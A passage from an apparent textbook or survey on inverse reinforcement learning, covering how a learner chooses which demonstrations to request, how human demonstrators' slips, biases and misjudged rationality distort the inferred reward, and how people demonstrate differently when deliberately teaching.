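Bajgar and colleagues built a grid where this rule fails completely. One cell is a "jail" that nobody can leave, so all five actions there are equally good and a demonstration that starts there never reaches another cell. The rule chose the jail as the starting point every time, so the learner gained nothing useful. In an earlier workshop paper, they found that on a grid without a jail the rule did better than random choice at first and then levelled off. Early on, her actions are unpredictable mostly because the learner knows little, but later mostly because of her own randomness. Information gain subtracts that randomness, so the east gate scores zero.

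### Learning the reward or learning a reliable policy

Reward learning can have two goals. A biologist who infers what a mouse in a maze wants is interested in the reward itself. A robot's owner may care only that the robot behaves well, in which case measuring exactly how bad a place is wastes her time if the robot already avoids it. Bajgar and colleagues propose a rule for each goal.

Reward-EIG (expected information gain) chooses the starting state where a demonstration is expected to give the learner the most information about the reward. PAC-EIG aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct, meaning the probability of its regret reaching ε is at most δ. With both set to 0.1, for example, the learner must assign a probability of at least 90% to the regret being below 0.1.

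PAC-EIG compares the action the robot would take in each state with every alternative, and gives each comparison one of three labels:

- "correct" if the alternative is no better
- "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ)
- "not correct" if the alternative is better by at least that much

The labels depend on the true reward, so the learner has to infer them. It asks for a demonstration from the starting state that should yield the most information about them. To estimate this information, it draws sets of Q-values from its posterior, simulates the demonstrations each set would produce, and calculates how much better it could predict those demonstrations if it were given the labels.

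In the yard, the south gate scores highest under both rules, with 0.62 bits for Reward-EIG and 0.61 for PAC-EIG. If the yard had only the north gate, its score would still be 0.18 bits under Reward-EIG, but it would be zero under PAC-EIG because the robot already has a best route.

Bajgar and colleagues show that a learner can miss useful demonstrations if it follows the seemingly simpler rule of asking wherever the answer would give the most information about the regret itself. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two others worth 50 and −100, but doesn't know which of the two is which. It takes the safe action, so its regret is certainly 50. A demonstration would therefore add no information about the regret, even though it could show the robot how to gain 50. PAC-EIG does ask for one, because it compares the safe action with each alternative separately, and those comparisons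 are uncertain.

### How many queries are enough

Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries that PAC-EIG needs. Suppose no policy meets the standard yet. In a problem with N states, there must then be a state where the robot's action has a probability of at least δ/N of falling short of the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more. While it is still learning, the robot always takes the action most likely to be best, so with k actions to choose from, that same action also has a probability of at least 1/k of being the best. A Boltzmann-rational expert would behave differently in these two cases, so seeing what she does there provides at least some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can collect that minimum only so many times. Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gives the limit:

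expected queries ≤ 4 ln 3 × N² k³ (k − 1)⁴ / [δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

The limit is far too loose for planning. For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about nine trillion queries. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim it is tight, and value it mainly as proof that the rule can't get stuck asking from an uninformative state, as Kweon's rule does in the jail.

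They also present the 2025 result as the first guarantee of its kind for imperfect experts. This claim needs qualifying because Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a limit on the number of queries when the expert sometimes picks a suboptimal action. Their result assumes a finite list of candidate rewards and that all suboptimal actions in a state are equally likely. The 2025 result covers Boltzmann errors and applies to the regret of the robot's policy.

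### Results on small grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules on 16 random instances of each of three kinds of grid, using a simulated expert whose β the learner knew.

On the grid with the jail, where each answer was a whole trajectory, both new rules found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 instances.

The second grid had 100 cells, each with its own random reward, and only two possible starting cells for the robot. The learner could ask for a single action in any cell. The best method was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each cell by how often the robot's policy would visit it. By the 50th query, it had reached zero regret and met the standard with ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and Brown and colleagues' rule all performed about equally, and much worse than the variant. The advantage therefore came from the weighting, which discounts cells the robot would rarely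 reach, but the proof covers the unweighted version.

On the third grid, with 64 cells and a robot that could start anywhere, the two new rules, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, did better than the 2009 rule, Kweon's rule and random choice. Brown and colleagues' rule roughly matched them, and Bajgar and colleagues call it a strong option despite their objection to it. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG did equally well on both goals, so it made no practical difference there whether a rule was designed to learn the reward or a policy.

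These grids are tiny, but estimating the posterior for the largest took about five minutes per query. With the faster QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues could also try Reward-EIG and the risk rule on a simulated lunar lander with continuous states, where both clearly did better than asking from random states.

### Choosing the dynamics

No choice of starting state removes the ambiguity of potential shaping, so a learner may want to change the yard itself. It could put up a fence, move an obstacle or alter the friction in a simulator. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) extends the idea of risk from starting states to whole environments. For each available environment, the learner finds the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve over its posterior. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this minimum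 is highest. In a yard with only one way across, this minimum is zero, because no policy can do worse than another. If it is zero in every environment, the posterior mean reward gives optimal behaviour in all of them.

The first test of this method used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. After two simulated demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had located all three goals and the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two.

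The second test used four continuous control tasks. The learner could pick from 20 variants of each task and received 50 demonstrations in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested the results on ten unseen variants. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the expert's.

| Task | Reward, chosen variants | Reward, random variants | Reward, one variant | Behaviour cloning, one variant |
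| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the variant carefully helped in the maze and probably with the swimmer. With the hopper and the cheetah, random variants did at least as well, so the gain over a single variant there came from variety, not careful choice. For the swimmer, behaviour cloning in one variant beat every learned reward by a wide margin, because the same movements worked whatever the gravity or the body.

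### Warm-up and active selection

Villin and colleagues wanted a rule for choosing dynamics that came with a guarantee. They observe that the learner can find out about a weight from an environment only if the demonstrator's behaviour there would change when the weight changes. The more sensitive her behaviour is to the weight, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs. The learner adds up the information it has gathered about each combination of weights, then looks for the environment that would reveal most about the combinations for which it has the least information.

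This sensitivity depends on the true reward, so the learner has to estimate it from its current guess of the reward, which may be badly wrong at the start. The method therefore has two phases. In the warm-up, the learner takes the environments in turn, without relying on its guess. In the active phase, it picks the environment where it expects demonstrations to add the most information about the reward, asks for them there, updates its guess and repeats.

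Villin and colleagues measure success by the largest shortfall from optimal behaviour in any of the available environments. They prove that, after a sufficient warm-up, this shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead cycles through the environments in turn, the proven bound on the shortfall grows with the number of environments, because many of the demonstrations may add no new information about the reward.

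Further error can arise in an environment outside the available set if some aspects of the reward matter there but aren't revealed by any available environment. Only a better set of environments can reduce this error, however many demonstrations people give.

The best-known result comes from a test with 100 random mazes. A learner that chose its mazes performed as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. However, the learner that achieved this saving skipped the warm-up that the guarantee requires. The version with a warm-up spent a third of its 100 rounds on it, because nobody can compute the required length exactly. Under the paper's condition, a sufficient warm-up would take more than ten million rounds with the settings of those experiments. The proof and the saving both support choosing the situation, but no single version of the method has both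 the guarantee and the saving.

The benefit also depends on the environments, and choosing carefully is worthwhile when a few are unusual and the rest are near-duplicates. In the uneven collection of ten small environments, where taking turns had barely improved on cloning, the largest shortfall in unfamiliar dynamics fell from 0.20 to 0.14 with active selection after a warm-up, and to 0.13 without one. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule reached 0.17. In the collection where the environments differed to a similar degree, all of these methods ended at about 0.03, and active selection made much the same choices as taking turns.

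A lab may also want to choose all the environments before the expert arrives. Villin and colleagues tried this, and it stayed competitive in the small random environments but did worse in the mazes than taking turns.

The two papers disagree about whether a maze in which every goal is out of reach is informative. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that such a maze provides no information, and their rule avoids it. Villin and colleagues' learner often chose one. Their simulated expert wanders evenly over the open cells when it can't reach a goal, so the learner can correctly infer that none of those cells is worth more than another. A person in the same maze would probably look for the exit or give up, and the learner would misread this behaviour as a preference among the cells.

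### What the guarantee assumes

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the environments have finitely many states and known dynamics, and that the expert makes Boltzmann-type errors with a known β. An appendix relaxes the last assumption. The expert may be slightly mistaken about the task or more random than the learner assumes, provided that some nearby reward explains her behaviour in every environment. The guarantee then holds with an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall, which more demonstrations can't remove. If only β is wrong, the limit on this shortfall grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so the limit is four times as high when β is 20% out as when it is 10% out.

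The condition about every environment is the hardest to meet. It holds for someone who is equally careless everywhere, but not for someone who copes well in familiar yards and badly in unfamiliar ones. An active learner may well choose unfamiliar yards, since its uncertainty tends to be greatest there. In a motorway simulation, Brown and colleagues found that as they supplied more demonstrations, the learner's questions moved towards rare states and corner cases.

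### Asking a real person

Brown and colleagues drove the simulated car themselves, with a keyboard. Bajgar, Kleine Buening, Villin and their colleagues used only programs as experts in their experiments, and these perform equally well from any state, however often they are moved.

*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of situation affects the people giving demonstrations. The robot chooses the starting state of each demonstration, but this isn't IRL, because the robot learns a policy from a reward it already has. In the study, 26 people used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube past an obstacle. For half of them, the robot asked for demonstrations that started close to the goal, then gradually moved the starting points further away. For the other half, it asked for demonstrations starting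 wherever it was most uncertain.

Each person first gave ten successful demonstrations from starting positions they chose, then ten from positions the robot chose. They then chose ten positions themselves again, first for the same task and then for a harder one with a second obstacle. The table gives medians, except for the row on recognising the robot's strategy.

| | Easy to hard | Most uncertain |
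| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attempts while giving the robot's ten demonstrations | 5 | 11 |
| People who recognised the robot's strategy | 62% | 8% |
| Robot's success after people chose the positions again | 90% | 0% |
| Robot's success on the harder task | 45% | 0% |

The easy-to-hard group also needed about 40% as much time for the robot's ten demonstrations. The groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because everyone struggled with the joystick.

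Some of these differences have simple explanations. A demonstration that begins near the goal is shorter and easier, so it should take less time and fail less often. The success rates in the last two rows depend on the learning algorithm as well as the teaching, because Hou and colleagues trained each group's robot with a different algorithm. When both algorithms learned the original task from one expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard robot reached 100% success and the other about 40%. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference in success rates came from better teaching and how much from a better algorithm.

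The row on recognising the strategy doesn't have this problem. People could see what the easy-to-hard robot was doing, and 54% of that group said they then chose positions of increasing difficulty themselves. In the other group, 38% reported changing their approach, often without understanding why the robot had needed help where it did. So the order of a robot's requests can affect the demonstrations people choose to give without being asked.

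The selection rules assume the same β in every situation, so the higher failure rate matters for them too, even if harder starting positions caused all of it. A demonstration from the south gate gives 0.62 bits if β is 1. If the yard looks unfamiliar from there and her β drops to 0.3, it gives only 0.14 bits, less than the 0.18 bits from the north gate, where she knows her way.

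## When the demonstrator errs, or the learner misjudges her

If an unfamiliar yard lowers the demonstrator's β to 0.3 and the learner still assumes that β is 1, it misreads her demonstrations. Three other faults can also mislead the learner: the demonstrator may lack the skill to do what she intends, she may have a bias that pushes her the same way every time, or the learner may be wrong about which options she was choosing among. The four faults overlap, but each distorts the inferred reward differently.

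### Slips and lack of skill

Suppose w is 4, so she wants to keep to the paving along C. The controls are awkward, and on three walks in ten she slips onto the grass and finishes along B. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that someone with w = 4 takes B on only 12% of walks. If w can be any number, a learner using that formula will settle at about 2.9 after enough walks, because it treats the slips as evidence of a milder dislike of grass. The formula assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but a joystick can slip just as often when the mistake is serious.

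Unskilled people can also fail in the same direction every time. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded 10 people landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad whose position varied. The pilots generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was away from the middle. The unknown reward was the pad's position, so a learner that assumes the pilots are skilled will tend to place the pad short of where it really is.

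Lack of skill is the easiest fault to notice because attempts end in crashes, vary more than the task requires, and improve with practice or better controls. Comparisons mostly avoid the problem because nobody has to steer, which is one reason they helped people who struggled with the keyboard in DemPref's user study.

### Biases that repetition doesn't remove

Now suppose w is 4 but she wrongly believes that the paved route takes 12 steps instead of 8. She then scores B at −10 and C at −12, so with β = 1 she takes B on 86% of days. After five walks along B, the learner is more than 99% sure that w is 1.5. Unlike random slips, her mistake produces very little variation in her choices, and each further demonstration makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

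People's attitude to risk can have a similar effect. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated, they would get a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red 95% of the time in one version and 5% of the time in the other. Most people stopped in both, although stopping was the better choice only in the first.

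The Boltzmann formula never gives the worse of two options more than half the probability, so no β can explain a majority choosing the worse option. Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give small probabilities too much weight and may feel losses more strongly than gains. With an exponent of 0.69, a typical estimate for losses, a 5% chance counts as about 11%, so the expected cost of the ticket feels like $56 instead of $25. This model predicted the drivers' answers better than the Boltzmann formula did.

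Here the fines were known, but a reward learner usually has to infer such costs from behaviour. If it ignored the bias, it would overestimate how much people mind tickets. However, the study tested predictions of behaviour, not inferred rewards, and nobody paid a real fine. Some people may also have stopped because running a red light is dangerous, a risk the experimenters' reward left out, in which case they made no mistake.

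These people were choosing between two stated options, so asking for a choice doesn't remove the bias. Comparing two finished trajectories does avoid it, because each recording shows whether the light turned red or stayed yellow, but comparing two plans with uncertain outcomes has the same problem as a demonstration.

In 2017, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues found that people in a driving simulator tended to prefer an automated car that drove more cautiously than they did. A learner that perfectly inferred the reward behind their driving would therefore have produced a car they didn't want. These drivers may not have been biased, since someone may enjoy taking a bend fast when she is steering but dislike it as a passenger. Either way, the designer's remedy is to ask people to compare rides in the automated car.

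Chan and colleagues, who showed that some biases can make people more informative, also measured how much worse a learner infers the reward when its model of the person is wrong. Their simulated people acted in 20 random 10-state environments, and the learner chose among 64 candidate rewards. A learner that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

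In the merging example, the learner had the right model of the driver and needed 2 bits of information to identify her reward from four possibilities. A driver who planned three steps ahead supplied 1.00 bits, one who planned five steps ahead supplied 0.81, and one who planned seven steps ahead supplied 0.01. How far ahead a real person plans would be unknown, but an approximate model was often good enough. A learner that modelled the driver as short-sighted, but to the wrong degree or even with the wrong formula, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors.

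The learner can detect a bias like the mistaken route length only by observing the person in a second situation. If builders lay a paved path that is plainly eight steps long, she will take it and seem to dislike grass in one yard but hardly mind it in the other. This inconsistency shows that something is wrong with the learner's model. However, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough, in general, to distinguish a bias from a preference.

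### Overestimating and underestimating β

When w is 1.5 and β is 0.3, she walks A on about a quarter of days. The table shows what the learner concludes from one such walk if it assumes different values of β.

| Assumed β | Posterior, w = 0 | Posterior, w = 1.5 | Posterior, w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

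A learner that overestimates β treats a careless demonstration as a deliberate choice. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. In their simulated grid worlds, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and they advise designers who are unsure to choose a low value.

If the learner assumes too low a β, it learns too little from each demonstration. When the demonstrator's β is really 3, one walk along B should make the learner 99% sure that w is 1.5. A learner that assumes 0.3 is only 37% sure after that walk, and she would have to walk B 25 times in a row before it was 95% sure.

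Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is safe when the person never errs, because no reward is then more likely than her true one, whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the normaliser, and the claim is false in general. Suppose w is 1.5 and she always walks B. A learner that allows any w and assumes β = 0.3 predicts that, at her true w, she will cross 1.21 cells of grass on average. She crosses only one, so the learner raises w to 2.1, where the predicted average is also one. C is then slightly better than B, so the robot takes C, which she has never walked. More demonstrations won't correct this. The advice to err on the low side is still reasonable when there are few demonstrations, as in the experiments behind it.

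Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, which seems to suggest that β hardly matters. Their learner can rescale the whole reward, so a wrong β changes the size of the penalties but not their ratio.

A learner that has fixed the step penalty at 1 can't make that adjustment. If the true w is 1.5 and her β is 0.3, but the learner assumes β is 3, it estimates w as 1.27. If builders then fence off B, the robot crosses the grass along A, although C would be better. Fixing the unit of reward therefore makes the learner depend on having the right β.

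The learner can detect a wrong β only from repeated demonstrations. With w = 1.5, a learner that assumes β = 3 expects her to take B on 79% of days, but if her β is actually 0.3, she takes it on only 34%. Comparisons also have a β, which the learner can check by asking the same question again later, provided she doesn't answer from memory.

### Options she didn't know she had

Suppose she believes a fence still closes off the grass, although builders have removed it. C is the only route she thinks she can take, so she walks it whatever w is, and the posterior should stay at one third for each value. But the learner models her as choosing among all four routes, so it assigns w = 4 a probability of 0.73 after one walk and 0.89 after two. If she doesn't mind grass at all, the robot takes eight steps where four would do.

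The learner can't detect this error from her behaviour, because someone with w = 4 would do the same. It would have to ask her whether she knew she could cross the grass. The opposite error is easier to catch. If she takes a route that isn't in the learner's choice set, the learner can detect the error at once and fall back on some safe behaviour.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. They simulated people in four grid worlds with lava to find out which such errors do the most harm. Each person gave the best demonstration in her own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set.

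The table gives the average regret over 24 trials of each kind, measured against a robot that knew the person's real choice set. A negative number means that the error happened to help.

| Who could consider the best demonstration | The robot's assumed set, compared with hers | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 |
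| Only the robot | Larger | 0.23 |
| Only the robot | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The top two rows mirror each other exactly because the experiment drew the sets at random, and swapping the two sets turns one case into the other. There is no reason to expect the same symmetry in real mistakes about what people considered.

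In the bottom row, the person overlooks the best demonstration and the robot overlooks some of the bad ones she rejected. Her choice can then be the worst of the options the robot considers. In one example, she picked the better of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that she liked lava and longer routes. The 2.06 is unreliable because a single trial, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it, but the example shows how a robot can learn the opposite of what someone wants.

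In a fifth grid world, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who took the word "goal" to mean the end of the task, as a real person plausibly might, and considered only routes that finished there. She therefore missed the route that avoided the lava, and instead demonstrated a long one through it. The robot's regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a large choice set, because the errors in the bottom row occur only when the robot's set omits something the person considered. But the learner in the courtyard erred by assuming the largest possible set. Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey argued in 2021 for underestimating what people could have done. This works in the fence example, where a choice set containing only C leaves the posterior at the prior. But underestimating isn't reliably cautious, because in Freedman and colleagues' simulations a robot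 whose set was too small tended to be overconfident. Finding out what the demonstrator knew is better than relying on either rule.

In a comparison, the learner knows which options it showed her, but she can still misunderstand them. If she rejects A because she thinks the robot would hit the fence, the learner can infer as little about w from her answer as it could from her walk. She may also miss the grass in a short video, just as the shopper missed the cheaper packet. But the video will at least have shown her a route across the grass, which gives her a chance to mention the fence.

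### How far a small modelling error spreads

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, and Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, because she behaves as the model predicts except in a tiny range around the actions that the learner happened to record.

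They also prove a more encouraging result for people who aren't contrived in this way:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak as the weights change. The proof requires this curvature to be at least c everywhere.

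In the courtyard with β = 1 and w between 0 and 4, c is about 0.11. When she slipped onto B on three walks in ten, the divergence was 0.12, so the error in w can be at most about 1.5. The learner settled at 2.9 instead of 4, an error of 1.1.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They made the demonstrators short-sighted, overconfident about their control of the outcome, or still learning the task, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. For the spacecraft, they trained a policy to imitate the 10 pilots. As they gradually moved the learner's model from an expert towards that policy, the inferred pad position became more accurate. This improvement is partly true by construction, because they also used the imitation policy in place of the pilots to measure the error.

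Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They let the reward be a separate number for every possible transition and measure error on a scale from 0 to 1 by how differently two rewards rank policies. On this scale, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, such as the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error below 1, however small the difference between the person and the model.

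The cause is people with very faint preferences. They act almost at random whichever way their preferences point, so a tiny modelling error can lead the learner to infer the opposite preferences. The scale ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this as a complete reversal. Someone that indifferent would lose little from the mistake in the environment where she gave the demonstrations.

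Their results on the discount rate and the dynamics are more worrying. If the learner is wrong about either by any amount, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5, roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the learner's discount rate is off by 0.001. If the bench has a potential of 5, the shaping, which should cancel out, leaves a spurious reward of about 0.005. But demonstrations put no limit on the potential, and if it is 5,000, the spurious reward is 5.

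Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between reward weights, since two rewards can be very close by that measure yet rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best. Both criticisms are fair for a reward with a free number for every transition. They matter less in the courtyard, where the only unknown is w and there is no potential function to inflate. Restricting the reward to a few meaningful weights therefore protects against small modelling errors, as long as the restricted set still includes the true reward.

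The 2022 paper shows which errors a learner can tolerate without that restriction. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour can't tolerate any. With unlimited data, a Boltzmann learner finds an optimal policy for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. The woman who slipped onto B meets these conditions because she still took C on seven walks in ten, and at w = 2.9 the robot also takes C. The woman who misjudged the length of C doesn't meet them, because the route she took most often wasn't her best one.

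### Measuring β before relying on it

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a separate calibration phase. They tell the person which reward to pursue, watch how closely she follows it, and choose the β that makes her answers most likely. They repeat this for each kind of feedback. In the simulations, four practice rewards with five answers each were enough for the learner to perform almost as well as one that knew the true β.

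Ghosal and colleagues also tested estimating β with seven people in a grid world where the controls sometimes slipped. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The learner estimated β from four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. This worked better than assuming β = 1 for demonstrations, and no worse for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the two kinds of question. The sample was very small and demonstrations had deliberately been made hard, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

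In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. The learner underrated comparisons when it assumed a β of 1 for all three, and its results improved considerably when it used the right values to choose its questions. In another simulation, where the default β was too high for every kind of feedback, using the right values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

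Calibration requires people to act as if they wanted something they don't. If the experimenter tells the demonstrator that crossing a cell of grass is as bad as taking 1.5 extra steps, the learner measures how well she follows an instruction, and she may take more or less care when acting on her own wishes. The estimate can also become outdated when she gets tired or when the learner moves her to an unfamiliar yard.

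Fitting β can partly compensate for a bias. In simulations it helped with short-sighted people and with people who judge an experience by its most intense moment, though the learner often still did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so fitting it on one reward was little help with the next. Chan and colleagues' mistaken learner used a fixed β of 10, so some of the harm they warned about may have come from that high value rather than from ignoring the bias.

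### Learning more than the demonstrators knew

When nobody can demonstrate the task well, someone may still be able to say which attempts were better. In T-REX, a method that Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and co-authors published in 2019, people rank a set of poor demonstrations and the learner looks for a reward function that reproduces the ranking. If the function captures why the better attempts were better, it can assign higher reward to behaviour that beats all of them.

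Suppose the learner has seen only two walks across the courtyard, along A and D. If it treats both as ordinary demonstrations with β = 1, it gives w = 4 a probability of 0.0002, because someone who minds grass that much would hardly ever walk A. But suppose she also says that the walk along D was better. D beats A only if w is more than 3, and C is the best route whenever w is more than 2, so her ranking of two bad walks implies that the best route is C, which nobody has shown. If her ranking is subject to errors with β = 1, a learner that uses only the ranking still gives w = 4 a probability of 0.95.

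A ranking of demonstrations is a set of comparisons, so it has the same faults as other comparisons. Learning from a ranking also requires some attempts to be better than others. Kim and colleagues point out that the method doesn't apply to demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of a task. The method's theory gives conditions under which the learner improves on the demonstrators, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner recovers the rewards for which the best behaviour is optimal.

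Their own method is meant for such groups and assumes only an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. They tested it in a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one portal more than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the learned reward, so zero is ideal.

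| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increasingly skilled, shortfall limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, shortfall limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, none of the 20 people was close to optimal, but together they had used every portal, and the learner could combine what they knew. The maximum-entropy method hardly improved because it pools the demonstrations and gives higher rewards to whatever people do often, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing.

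Kim and colleagues found a similar difference with a small language model. Five scripted demonstrators wrote out arithmetic as a series of calls to five tools, and each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The reward learned from shortfall limits scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The reward learned with the maximum-entropy method did so only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

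The demonstrators in these experiments were programs. For human demonstrators, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results. But limits that are too tight can go unnoticed. Suppose w is 1.5, one person walks C, which is 0.5 short of the best route, and another walks A, which is 1 short. If the learner sets their limits at 0.4 and 0.8, no value of w satisfies both, which shows that at least one limit is wrong. If it sets them at 0.4 and 1.3, it concludes that w is between 1.6 and 1.65, a narrow range that excludes the true value, and no contradiction reveals the error.

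## Demonstrations given in order to teach

A person can also depart from her best route on purpose. When a robot asks her for a demonstration, she knows it will learn from what she does, so she may choose a route because it makes her wishes clear. The usual likelihood doesn't account for this, because it describes someone who is only doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner just washes her hands after touching the raw meat, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees her wash them thoroughly.

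### Doing and showing

In Ho and colleagues' model, a person who is simply doing a task follows the Boltzmann formula. An observer who assumes this can use Bayes' rule to work out P(w | τ), the posterior after seeing trajectory τ. A person who is showing the task chooses trajectories by how much probability this observer would then give to her true reward:

P_show(τ | w) = P(w | τ)^α / Σ P(w | τ′)^α, summing over every τ′ in T(s)

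At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she takes the most instructive trajectory more reliably.

Suppose w is 1.5 and both β and α are 1. The observer gives w = 1.5 a probability of 0.18 after a walk along A, 0.68 after B, 0.25 after C and 0.68 after D. These add up to 1.79, so she shows B with probability 0.68 / 1.79, or 38%.

| Route | Doing | Showing | Showing, with the reward counted |
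| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| B | 50% | 38% | 89% |
| C | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| D | 1% | 38% | 2% |

She shows D as often as B, because the observer learns the same from both and the formula doesn't include a penalty for D's four extra steps. Ho and colleagues predict roundabout demonstrations when the penalty for length is small, but someone who disliked walking would not show D this often.

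Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a later version of the model that puts the reward back. Applied to whole routes, it makes the probability of a demonstration proportional to

exp(β [R(τ; w) + κ (P(w | τ) − P(w))])

Here κ is how much she values teaching. The last column uses κ = 5, so she would walk up to five extra steps to take the observer from ruling out her true reward to being certain of it. She now takes B 89% of the time, so in this courtyard teaching mostly means being more careful.

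### What people do when they are showing

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner who didn't know the goal performed after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some paths were less revealing because they began like a path to a different goal. People showing the goal to a partner took a revealing path in an average of 1.82 out of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model didn't predict.

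In the second experiment, the grid had tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the walker 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own walk. People in the showing group also earned the points a partner would earn in a new grid after watching them. They visited a wider variety of safe colours than the other group and returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10. Both groups earned about the same for their own walks, because extra steps lost no points. A standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching learned the true reward better from the showing group's walks.

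A demonstrator can therefore help a learner that doesn't know she is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested how much it helps the learner to know. They showed 464 walks from the tile experiment to new people and asked which colours were safe. Watching a walk from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5. Telling observers that their partner was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

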